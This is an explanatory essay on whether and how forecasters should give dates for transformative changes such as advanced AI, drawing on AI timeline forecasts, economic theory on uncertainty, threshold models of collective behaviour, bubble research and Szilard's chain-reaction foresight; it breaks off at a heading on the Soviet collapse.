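# Whether to Give Dates When Forecasting Transformative Change

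## What a forecaster is asked for when asked "when?"

People who study large changes in societies, economies and the natural world are often asked when those changes will happen. Investors want to know when a market will crash, governments when a neighbouring regime will fall, coastal planners when an ice sheet will collapse, and, more recently, many people when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do most human work. A *dated forecast* is a statement that an event will happen by or around a given time, with or without a probability. Some forecasters think that a warning without a date is of little use, because nobody can check it or plan around it. Others think that people can reason well about what a change in a complex society would do and still have no way to tell when it will happen, so a date gives a false impression of knowledge. Economists have argued about this for a century,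 and with AI the argument has now reached governments.

Suppose a finance minister asks three advisers when AI will transform the economy. Her economist says "2030". A professional forecaster says there is a 10% chance it happens within a year and a 10% chance it happens after 2050. Her security adviser says nobody knows and she should start preparing now. All three could be basing their answers on the same forecast. The economist may be giving a single year from it and the forecaster its range, while the security adviser may think the range is too wide to be worth reporting as a year.

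### Whether, what and when

The minister's question combines separate claims about whether a change will come, what it will do, and when it will happen. Each needs its own evidence, and a person can be confident about one and ignorant about another. Seismologists can be sure that a fault under strain will slip again, and engineers can work out which buildings will fall when it does, but neither can name the year. Voters often know the date of an election years ahead but not the result. An economist might be quite sure that machines will some day do most office work, but be unsure whether wages would then rise or fall and have no view about which decade it will happen in.

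If a forecaster says only that something will come, no observation can contradict the claim as long as there is some future left. That is one reason people who hear such a claim ask for a date.

The "what" also needs care because the date depends on it. A *transformative change* is one large enough to alter how an economy or society works, and *transformative AI* is AI able to change the world on that scale, but writers set different thresholds for it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), looks for changes to civilisation as a whole, such as AI making half of all people permanently unemployable or doubling the global rate of technological progress. Other forecasters set a threshold for the AI's abilities rather than its effects. Many use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some define as a system that can do most economically valuable work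 at least as well as people and others define more strictly.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, separate three stages that people often describe with one word: the technical capability, its deployment in real organisations, and the transformation of society. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to put the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later. If the minister asks about the economy and her economist gives a date for a laboratory result, his answer may be correct but still mislead her. *AI timelines*, the usual name for forecasts of when a stated level of AI will arrive, mean little unless the reader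 knows which level the forecaster had in mind.

### Reading a date off a distribution

A *timing distribution* is a spread of probability over the possible dates of an event. One way to picture it is as a rising curve. Write F(t) for the chance that the event has happened by the end of year t. The curve begins near zero and climbs as the years pass, and the usual summary figures all come from it:

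- The *modal year* is the single most likely year, the one in which F climbs most.
- The *median year* is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, so that F reaches 50%.
- The *80% interval* is the span between the dates by which the event has a 10% and a 90% chance of having happened.

The curve F levels off at the probability the forecaster gives to the change ever happening. A forecaster who puts that probability at 40% can still name a modal year, but not a median year, because F never reaches 50%.

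These figures can lie far apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, has published timing distributions for several levels of AI. In March 2026, Forethought reproduced his distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, the median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The economist's "2030" is the median of such a distribution, and the forecaster's two figures of 10% mark the ends of the 80% interval. A colleague who preferred the mode could have told the minister "2028" just as honestly, although this distribution gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then. The mode is earlier than the median because the event cannot happen before today but could be delayed by decades, which gives the distribution a long tail of later dates.

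People who have to act year by year may want a different figure, the *hazard rate*, which is the chance that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. In the notation above, the hazard rate for year t is (F(t) − F(t−1)) / (1 − F(t−1)). The same idea works for longer periods. Ord's essay for Forethought divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms, with a 28% chance that the AI in question arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. If the current term ends without it, the chance for the next term becomes 35/72, or about 49%. If that term also ends without it, the chance for the following one is 13/37, or about 35%. So on this forecast, a few uneventful years would make arrival in the next term more likely than it first looked, provided that the forecaster had learned nothing else.

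*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather service gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about twenty of them. Similarly, if a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals for the dates of many events, about eight in ten of the dates should fall inside. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, so a single event is not enough. If AI transforms the economy in 2041, the forecaster who gave the minister an interval from next year to 2050 will be right, but so will someone who gave an interval twice as wide. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

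The minister may also need a *conditional forecast*, which predicts what will follow if a stated event happens. An example is "If AI takes over most office work, income-tax receipts will fall," which contains no date. A conditional forecast can also predict a date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. It defines that milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. If governments did slow development and the milestone came late, the delay would not count against the forecast. Sarma and colleagues would like forecasters to consider more such conditions, and to examine how different investment or diplomatic choices would change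 the dates, since a minister can influence those choices.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

All these terms express the forecaster's ignorance in percentages, but economists have long disputed whether that is always possible. An insurer who quotes a 1% chance of a house fire has counted fires in many similar houses, but nobody has a comparable set of economies transformed by AI. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases like the insurer's, in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which people don't know this, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

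Knight also saw why the two are easy to confuse. A person with an opinion about a unique event will still express it as so many successes in so many trials, and will then feel about it as he would about any other probability. The forecaster's "10% within a year" is expressed the same way as the insurer's 1%, and the minister cannot tell from the number alone what it is based on.

John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew a similar line with examples. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was only slightly uncertain, and the weather only moderately so. The prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention were all uncertain. About such matters, he wrote, "We simply do not know." His examples are mostly about timing or a value at a distant date, and the one about inventions is close to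 what the minister is asking. Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and do so as if they had properly calculated the probabilities. Sheila Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads him as holding that quantifiable risk is the special case and that uncertainty comes in degrees. This leaves room for a forecast based partly on counted cases and partly on judgement.

The modern term is *deep uncertainty*. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in another RAND study, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow and gave it their own definition. They call a decision deeply uncertain when experts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how a system's variables interact, the probabilities to put on the key variables, and how to value the possible outcomes. The first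 two bear directly on dates, because informed people who cannot agree on a system's model or the probabilities of its outcomes have no shared distribution from which to read a year.

For Knight, uncertainty depends on whether the event belongs to a group that somebody could count. For Lempert and his co-authors, it also depends on whether the people involved in the decision agree. One adviser may have a precise timing distribution and complete confidence in it, but the minister will still face deep uncertainty if her other advisers, equally well informed, reject the model that produced it.

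### Four ways to answer

Forecasters of AI have taken at least four positions on what to tell someone like her.

Some forecasters, including Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, publish dates with probabilities for precisely described milestones. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they intended to revise their forecasts regularly as evidence came in. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues judged that a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

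Others would publish only broad distributions. Ord takes this view in his essay for Forethought, which gives his own distribution for transformative AI, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

Another group declines to give a date but still urges action. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not claim to be able to make the "hard call" of exactly when dangerous AI will arrive, as they explain in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

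Some analysts distrust numerical forecasts and plan for resilience. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) offers methods for choosing among policies when the future is too hard to predict to rely on a best estimate. Sarma and colleagues take a milder form of the same view. They would use forecasts to build scenarios, and would have governments ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will come.

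One person can hold more than one of these positions. Kokotajlo, for example, publishes dates, and the distribution behind them in March 2026 was broad. A listener can also misuse any of the answers. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord lists common mistakes, including remembering a single number and ignoring the error bars, using the same words to forecast very different things, and treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. The minister could make the first mistake with her economist's "2030" and the last with her security adviser's reply.

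### The decisions in order

The adviser who has to brief her faces a series of decisions, and it helps to take them in order because an early one can make a later one unnecessary. The adviser first has to judge whether anybody could know the date of a change in a system of this kind. Even if nobody could, the adviser may still be able to say a good deal about what the change will bring. One way to do this is what the economist Friedrich Hayek called *pattern prediction*, which means predicting the kind of outcome a complex system will produce without predicting its particulars. The adviser can then look at how earlier forecasters fared when they named dates, in AI and in other fields.

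The adviser's next question is whether the minister's decision depends on the date. She might fund some measures whatever the year and hold others until a *trigger*, an observable event that she and her officials have agreed in advance will start a planned action. The adviser needs to settle whether to give a date, and whether to give it as a year, a range or a full distribution, only if her decision depends on it.

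Publishing a date can also make a warning more urgent, and it can damage the forecaster's credibility if the year passes without the predicted change. It can even change the outcome, as in a bank run, where a prediction that depositors will panic may start the panic. A *reflexive forecast* is one whose publication changes the chance of what it predicts, and an adviser who expects that effect has to allow for it before speaking. The last decision, best made on the day the forecast is published, is what new evidence would change the date and what result would show that the forecaster was wrong.

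## Judging whether the date can be known at all

People who say that nobody can know the date of a change may mean only that nobody can name the year, or they may be making the much stronger claim that nobody can say even which decades are more likely than others. An actuary cannot tell a healthy 40-year-old the year she will die, but can tell her that she is more likely to die in her eighties than in her fifties. Similarly, if only the year of a change is unknowable, an adviser can still give the finance minister useful estimates of how likely the change is in different periods. Several writers have explained why social changes are hard to date, and most of their arguments support the weaker claim better than the stronger one.

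### Too many facts to fill in the model

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) argued that economists had gone wrong by copying physics. Physicists made their great advances in fields where a few variables account for what happens, but the outcome in a market depends on many people, each of whom knows things nobody else knows. Economists can write equations for how prices, wages and demand fit together, but they cannot collect all the numbers the equations need.

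Hayek used a distinction by the mathematician Warren Weaver to explain why averages can't always replace facts about individual elements. In what Weaver called "unorganized complexity", the relative frequency of different kinds of element is enough, so an insurer can predict how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. In "organized complexity", the result also depends on how the individual elements connect. For example, two countries might have the same share of weak banks, but a panic would spread further in the one whose strong banks had lent heavily to the weak ones.

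Hayek used a ball game between players of about equal skill to show what can be predicted without full information. Someone who knew how attentive each player was, and the state of their hearts, lungs and muscles at every moment, could probably predict the result. Spectators cannot know this, but if they know the rules of various games, they can soon tell which one they are watching and what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek called this pattern prediction, and stressed that it counts as science because it can turn out false. He made such a prediction in the lecture. He thought governments had drawn workers into jobs that would last only as long as inflation kept accelerating, and he predicted substantial unemployment once the acceleration stopped, but gave no date.

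On this view, the date of a crash is as hard to predict as the score of the game, because it depends on who sells first, what they heard that morning and who had lent to them. But Hayek thought the difficulty was a shortage of facts, and that if economists could somehow gather them all, computers would make the prediction easy. His argument is therefore weaker for some dates, because they depend on few facts.

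The philosopher Scott Scheall (2015), in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls this shortage the "data problem" and finds a separate "theory problem" implied in Hayek's other writings. The theory problem is that the equations may leave out variables that matter, in which case even complete data would not yield a date. A scientist who knows all the variables in the full theory of an event, and all their values, can predict exactly what will happen. One who knows the variables but none of the values can make a pattern prediction. If the theory lacks a variable, part of the pattern is missing, and if it lacks too many, it predicts nothing. Scheall adds that a full theory of a social event may have to combine several disciplines, and that some relevant factors may belong to no existing discipline.

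Before COVID-19, the British government had listed a pandemic on its risk register and run at least one exercise to prepare for one, but it did not foresee what the pandemic would do in Britain. Jana Bacevic, in *What can we (not) know about the future*, a paper for the British Academy, blames this partly on how the government organised its advice. One group of experts modelled the spread of the virus and another advised on public behaviour, but nobody had a method for working out how people would change their behaviour as they learned how dangerous the virus was, and more data on either subject would not have provided one.

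A forecaster who knows that data are missing can widen the interval. A missing variable is more dangerous because the forecaster may not know about it and so may publish an interval that is much too narrow.

### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that it is logically impossible to predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could say today what scientists will first learn tomorrow would already know it.

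Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) makes the point with a story about a Stone Age forecaster who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel.

The story shows that nobody can fully describe an invention before inventing it, but people can describe what it will do. The Stone Age forecaster could have said, "Within ten years, one person will be able to move a load that now takes four," without having any idea how. "AI that can do most office work" is the same kind of description, and a forecaster can give it a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 without contradicting Popper's logic. That logic is a much more serious obstacle to predicting changes that nobody has yet imagined, since a forecaster cannot put a date on something without having thought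 of it.

A forecaster still needs a basis for the 30%. One might look at how long researchers took to solve similar problems, or extend a trend in how well machines perform. Popper accepted that there are trends in history, but he denied that they are laws. A trend depends on conditions that may change, and he warned that one that had lasted for centuries could end within a decade. Anyone who extends a trend in technology assumes that discoveries will keep coming at about the same rate.

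Popper's obstacle also disappears when somebody else has already made the discovery. In 1949 American officials knew how to build an atomic bomb and wanted to know when the Soviet Union would have one. In July the Central Intelligence Agency reported that the most probable date was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb the following month. The agency lacked facts about the Soviet programme, which is the problem Hayek described.

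Much of the disagreement about dates for AI is over whether a discovery is missing. A forecaster who thinks existing methods need only more computing power and data can extrapolate those quantities, but one who thinks researchers still lack an important idea has to guess how long they will take to find something nobody can yet describe. These two forecasters could agree about every test result published so far and still give dates decades apart.

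### Crowds near a threshold

A date can stay unknown even if the theory is complete and there is nothing left to discover. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), shows how with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before he or she will join. One person has a threshold of 0, the next has 1, and so on up to 99.

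The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 now sees one rioter and joins in. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and the process continues until all 100 people are rioting.

Suppose one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same. The first person breaks the window as before, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The crowd's average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, too little for any survey to detect. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

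The evenly spaced thresholds make this example unusually fragile, but Granovetter found similar jumps in more realistic crowds. He used thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25 and varied their spread. When the standard deviation passed about 12.2, the number of rioters jumped from about 6 to nearly 100.

Suppose people's thresholds fall slowly over several years as food prices rise. An observer would see a few small protests, then a few more, and then an uprising. The size of the protests would have given little warning of how close the uprising was.

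Some crowds are much easier to predict. Suppose five people have a threshold of 0 and the other 95 have thresholds running from 1 to 95. Any four people could refuse to riot and the other 96 still would, because there are always more rioters than the next person needs. An observer who knew that five people would start could confidently forecast a riot. The threshold argument works best when there are only just enough rioters at each step to bring in the next person, and a forecaster who relies on it needs some reason to think this is the case.

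In real revolutions, people also conceal their thresholds. In *Now Out of Never*, the economist Timur Kuran (1991) tried to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 had surprised almost everyone. People who hate a repressive government may support it in public because they fear the consequences of opposing it. Each of them knows their own opinion but can see only how others behave.

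Kuran imagined a society of ten people whose thresholds, as percentages of the population, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. At first, only one person opposes the government. If the second person's threshold then falls from 20 to 10, perhaps after a bad encounter with an official, that person joins, the third follows, and opposition grows to 90%. Another society looks identical beforehand and differs only in that the third person's threshold is 30 instead of 20. There, the same change in the second person's threshold raises opposition to only 20%.

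Asking the people involved would not have helped much in 1989. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans by the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. It asked whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said they had, 18% said they had but not so soon, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. Many of these people had marched in the revolution. Honest secret polls might have revealed how unpopular the government was, but people may not know how many others would have to protest before they joined in until they see a crowd.

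A surprise does not always show that the date was unknowable. Almost nobody foresaw the violent break-up of Yugoslavia in the 1990s either, but Bacevic explains this without appealing to hidden opinions. Experts on a country owe their standing to its existence, so they tend to assume that it will last. She calls this "epistemic attachment". Forecasters can reduce this bias by consulting people whose careers do not depend on the thing in question, but no consultation could have revealed the thresholds of ten million strangers.

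### Systems that people keep repairing

A ruler standing upright on a fingertip is a common picture of an unstable system. The blog Farnam Street repeats a version from an investment newsletter, in which the ruler's position is the fundamental cause of its fall and the puff of air that tips it over is secondary. But the person balancing the ruler can see it start to lean and move a hand to correct it, so how long it stays up depends partly on that person's skill.

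The late Jim Rutt, a technology executive and former chair of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, thought about society in this way. He helped found Game B, a movement to design a replacement for the present social and economic order. He believed that this order was unstable but did not think anyone could say when it would fail. In the Denizen podcast episode *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, he said that people in a society are hard to predict because they act strategically, and that studying complexity had made him more modest about forecasting. At 14, he recalled in his own *EP 332 Worldviews*, he had thought that someone who knew the position and motion of every particle might be able to predict the future for ever.

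Early in 2020, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Bonus*, he said that he and his colleagues in the movement had been expecting a crisis but had considered its timing almost completely unpredictable, and that they were not ready when the pandemic came. He distinguished two ways a society can respond to a shock. It may return to its earlier state, as a body does after a cold, or it may move permanently onto a different path, like a farmer who loses a leg in an accident. He guessed that at least 90% of people wanted life to go back to normal, and he saw the most committed of them as a strong force pulling society back. So a forecaster who correctly predicted a shock in 2020 could still have been wrong about whether it would transform society.

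*Why Civilizational Collapse Timelines Are Unknowable* gives the fullest version of the argument about repairs, though it is an AI-assisted summary of Rutt's views and the wording may not be his. It describes equally credible scenarios in which the present order begins to break down tomorrow, perhaps through a debt crisis or a nuclear exchange, or lasts another forty years because people keep absorbing shocks and fixing weaknesses. The summary compares this to a geological fault, where people can see the danger but can't tell when the earthquake will come. The comparison leaves out the most interesting part of the argument, which is that people, unlike rock, can notice strain and do something about it.

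People who share this diagnosis can disagree about the timing. Jordan Hall, another founder of Game B, also thinks that most responses to society's problems have been superficial repairs, as he explained in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 8*. Rutt introduced him there as someone well known for saying that the present order would end soon. Hall told Denizen that his estimate of the time remaining had kept shrinking between 2013 and 2018. Even Rutt gave a very loose date in the 2020 recording, when he said that society was heading for a cliff "sometime this century" if it did not change.

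Someone who says that a system is unstable, and explains every quiet decade by saying that people must have repaired it, can never be proved wrong. To make the claim testable, the forecaster has to say what the repairs use up. For example, a central bank that has $24 billion in foreign reserves and spends $2 billion a month propping up its currency can continue for at most a year. Investors can do the same sum and may well sell the currency before the reserves run out, so people's reactions can bring a date forward as well as push it back.

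Repairs may also turn a sudden collapse into a gradual decline. Do the Math's *Two Murphys, Part 2* (2026), which discusses what happens when humanity uses more than the planet can supply, includes the suggestion that the most likely outcome is a long period of muddling through. Economies would alternate between growth and stagnation while the energy system slowly changed. No day or year would then stand out as the date of the collapse, and any date given would depend on how much decline the forecaster counted as collapse.

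### What an unknown hazard rate does to the date

Even a forecaster who knows the exact odds of an event can be left with a wide interval for its date. Suppose the event has a hazard rate of 5% a year, and that the forecaster knows this rate and it never changes. The chance of getting through t years without the event is 0.95^t, so F(t), the chance that it has happened by then, is 1 − 0.95^t. This reaches 10% after about 2 years, 50% after 13.5 years and 90% after about 45 years, which makes the 80% interval about 43 years wide.

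Real forecasters rarely know the hazard rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. F(t) is now 1 − ½(0.98^t + 0.80^t). The median is about 8 years, and the 80% interval runs from about 1 year to about 80. A useful comparison is a hazard rate known to be 11%, the average of 2% and 20%.

| Hazard rate | Median wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, known | 13.5 years | 2 to 45 years |
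| 11%, known | 6 years | 1 to 20 years |
| 2% or 20%, equally likely | 8 years | 1 to 80 years |

The chance of the event in the first year is 11% in both of the last two rows. Not knowing which hazard rate is right barely changes the early end of the interval, but it moves the late end from 20 years to 80. Not knowing how well repairs will work has a similar effect. A repair that cut a 5% hazard rate to 2.5% would double the median wait, from 13.5 years to about 27.

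When the hazard rate is uncertain, quiet years are also evidence about which rate is right. After ten years without the event, the chance that the rate is the lower one rises from 50% to 88%. The forecaster should then give the event about a 4% chance of happening in the following year, down from 11% at the start, and expect a median wait of another 28 years. In Kokotajlo's distribution for AI, by contrast, an uneventful presidential term raised the chance for the next one from 35% to 49%, because he expected AI to keep improving in the meantime. Whether a quiet decade should make the minister more or less worried therefore depends on whether something that makes the event more likely is building up while she waits.

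### Changes that can be dated

Forecasters can often do much better when something builds up steadily. Everyone who will turn 70 in 2060 is already in their thirties, so a government can estimate the number of pensioners that year with a fairly small error. It does not know when any one of them will die, but the differences between individuals average out across the population.

If a farming region depends on 60 metres of groundwater and the water level falls by 1.8 to 2.2 metres a year, the water will run out in 27 to 33 years. That range is only 6 years wide, although the event is further away than the median of any row in the table. The forecast relies on knowing how far the water can fall before the wells fail, as well as how fast it is falling. If the wells might fail after a drop of 40 to 80 metres, the range becomes 18 to 44 years.

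AI forecasters who extrapolate from computing power face the same problem, because they don't know how much of it transformative AI needs. Suppose that one of them has no idea whether it needs a certain amount or a thousand times as much. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. If the available computing power doubles every two years, the possible dates span about 20 years, but if it doubles every six months, they span only about 5. Rapid growth can therefore make a date easier to estimate, provided that the growth continues and that computing power is what matters.

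Elections, treaty expirations and loan repayments have dates that anyone can look up, and these dates can help forecasters estimate when changes without a timetable might happen. If half of a government's debt falls due in 2029, a forecaster has good reason to give a debt crisis a higher hazard rate that year than in 2028, even without knowing whether there will be a crisis at all.

Even when nobody can pin down a date, its probability distribution may be informative. In *Earthquake Outlook for the San Francisco Bay Region*, for example, the US Geological Survey (2016) estimated a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the region between 2014 and 2043. That is equivalent to a constant hazard rate of about 4% a year, close to the first row of the table. Ord takes a similar view of AI in his essay for Forethought. He thinks there is too little evidence to fix the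 date, but that people can plan sensibly without waiting for more. AI forecasters have to rely much more on judgement, however, than seismologists, who can base their estimates on long records of past earthquakes.

### Questions to ask about a particular change

To decide what sort of answer about timing to expect, an adviser can first ask whether something is moving steadily towards a known level, as with the groundwater, or whether the change depends on a trigger. For AI the answer is mixed, because forecasters can measure the growth in computing power but disagree about how much would be enough.

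The next thing to look for is feedback, where action by one person or firm leads others to do the same. A company might put off replacing its office staff with AI until several of its competitors have done so, so the industry would have thresholds like those of Granovetter's crowd. Adoption could then stay low for years before rising very quickly, and the minister could infer little about next year's adoption from a low figure this year.

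The adviser should also ask whether the change depends on a discovery. If it does, the adviser may be able to estimate a rough hazard rate by counting similar discoveries. If experts disagree about whether any discovery is needed, the distribution has to cover both possibilities, as in the case where the hazard rate was either 2% or 20%. One group's median would leave out the other group's view.

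Finally, the adviser needs to know who will respond to the coming change or to the forecast itself, what they can do and how long they can keep doing it. With AI, a government might restrict the largest training runs while companies raise their spending to get ahead of the restrictions. The first response would delay the change and the second would bring it forward, so the adviser cannot simply add a few years for caution.

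## Saying what will follow without saying when

An adviser who decides that nobody can predict when a change will come may still be able to predict what will happen. For example, a gambler might start with 100 chips and bet one on red at every spin of a European roulette wheel, where 18 of the 37 pockets are red. If she never stops, she will almost certainly lose all her chips. This will take 3,700 spins on average, but the 80% interval runs from about 1,500 spins to about 6,600. A friend who wants to persuade her to stop can point to the likely loss without knowing when it will happen.

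### Reasons that leave out the date

A roulette player may win for hours or lose from the start, but the odds are slightly against her on every spin, so she will go broke if she plays long enough.

A forecaster can also argue from a constraint. A country that imports more than it exports has to cover the difference by borrowing or selling assets, so whenever foreigners stop lending and buying, it must import less or export more. Other arguments start from an incentive. If software does a clerk's work for half the price, a firm that keeps its clerks will have higher costs than rivals that use the software, so most firms will probably switch eventually.

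These arguments assume that nobody changes the conditions. The gambler can go home, the country can find a new lender and a government can tax the software. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI more capable than people will arrive but decline to say when, and their argument has the same difficulty. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, sets out their reasons. Companies are trying to build such AI and expect to profit from it, AI systems may speed up the research, and nothing in physics limits machines to human ability. The point about physics shows only that the technology is possible, so the prediction depends mainly on the incentives. Governments could override those incentives with a ban, which Yudkowsky and Soares want.

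### Starting the clock at the condition

The forecast "If AI takes over most office work, income-tax receipts will fall" gives the minister no way to tell when it has failed. A better version might be "If AI does more than half of this country's office work, there is an 80% chance that income-tax receipts will be at least 10% lower three years later." The three years begin only when AI passes the halfway mark, so the forecaster still doesn't have to say when that will happen. If receipts fall by less than 10% over those three years, that counts against the forecaster, but if AI never does more than half the work, the forecast is neither right nor wrong.

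Economists have made forecasts of almost this form about share prices. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested whether anyone can identify a price bubble in advance, which the economist Eugene Fama doubts. Fama defines a bubble as an irrational strong rise in price that implies a predictable strong decline. They searched American share returns from 1926 to 2014 for industries that had gained at least 100% in two years, both outright and relative to the market. The industries also had to have gained at least 50% over five years, to exclude shares that were merely recovering from a slump. Of the 40 industries that qualified, 21 crashed, meaning that they fell at least 40% from a peak within the next two years. The economists then varied the size of the rise and repeated the exercise in other countries.

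| Gain over the previous two years | Chance of a crash within two years, US industries | Chance of a crash within two years, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including losses | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Fama was still right about average returns. The 40 American industries returned about 0% on average in the two years after doubling, which was not unusually low, because the 19 that did not crash gained 46%. An investor could know that a crash had become much more likely and still make no money by betting on one.

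Timing was a large part of the difficulty. In the 21 industries that crashed, prices peaked about six months after the economists' test first identified the industry, and rose another 30% on average in the meantime. The delay varied widely. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, the test identified German shares 23 months before their peak but Swiss shares only at their peak. American health shares had doubled by April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

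The result does give some information about timing, as a hazard rate. If the risk is constant over the two years, a 14% chance of a crash works out to about 7% a year, and a 53% chance to about 31% a year. An investor who sees an industry double can therefore treat the risk of a crash as roughly four times the usual level, even without knowing the month in which one would happen.

The two-year limit also means the forecast can be proved wrong. The economist Robert Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, and prices then doubled before they fell. Greenwood and colleagues chose a short window so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996 and claim to be right because of a crash in 2000.

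Forty cases are a small sample, and they overlap, with four coming from the technology boom alone. After a price rise of 150%, 3 of the 15 American industries and a third of the foreign ones did not crash, so the economists go too far when they describe a crash as nearly certain apart from its timing. Other conditions can improve the forecast, since crashes were more likely when volatility was increasing, when firms were issuing many new shares and when the price rise was speeding up. Sales growth, which might have shown that a boom was justified, did not help distinguish the American industries that crashed from those that did not.

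### Szilard and the chain reaction

Forecasters can study what happened after past doublings in share prices, but the physicist Leo Szilard had no past cases of nuclear weapons to study when he applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934. He had reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough mass would keep the reaction going and release a great deal of energy. In 1936 he told the British Admiralty that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016).

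Yudkowsky and Soares cite Szilard as someone who foresaw a technology but could not say when it would arrive. The researcher Katja Grace examined his record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, to find out whether the usual story was true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes her conclusions and credits Szilard with predicting that a chain reaction was possible and how powerful the bombs would be.

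Szilard was wrong about much of the rest. The historian Alex Wellerstein examined the patent on his blog, Restricted Data, and concluded that it did not describe a bomb and barely described a reactor. Szilard knew of no element that behaved as he needed and had no evidence that one existed. He relied partly on clusters of two or four neutrons that nobody had shown to exist, and one reaction he proposed, in beryllium, would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. He did not imagine fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that powers nuclear bombs.

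Szilard even gave up on the idea just before events proved him right. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that after disappointing experiments with indium, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. In January he heard that the chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium, and he saw at once that the fragments ought to emit neutrons. He cabled the Admiralty on 26 January to cancel his letter. On 3 March he and a colleague, Walter Zinn, tested uranium and saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Any date he had given that winter for a bomb would have changed a great deal within about five weeks, but the reasoning from "more neutrons out than in" to a chain reaction would have stayed the same.

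That August, Szilard drafted a warning to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) said it was almost certain that physicists could achieve a chain reaction "in the immediate future". He called powerful bombs "conceivable – though much less certain" and gave no date for them. He also thought they might be too heavy for aircraft and described one arriving in a port by boat, but American aircraft dropped two on Japan six years later.

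Officials could give a reasonable date once the missing discovery had been made and only the engineering remained. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, estimated in late 1942 that atomic bomb production would begin around the end of 1944 or the start of 1945 and cost $400 million. The first bombs were ready in mid-July 1945, and the project cost $2 billion. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian's view is that Bush's accuracy about the date was something of a coincidence, because the work did not go as he had planned.

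Perhaps the best dateless forecast came from reasoning about an incentive. During the war, Szilard, Bush and the physicist Niels Bohr all worried that once one country had the bomb, others would race to get it. They were right, whereas the Central Intelligence Agency's date for the Soviet bomb was nearly four years too late.

The case is weaker evidence for foresight than it looks. Wellerstein thinks that physicists in 1934 had good reason to ignore Szilard, since no experiment supported his speculations. People study him now because the kind of reaction he needed turned out to exist, and they rarely study inventors whose hypothetical reactions were never found. Szilard's early thinking did give him a head start, because in January 1939 he already knew which measurement to make.

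### Four forecasts of the Soviet collapse

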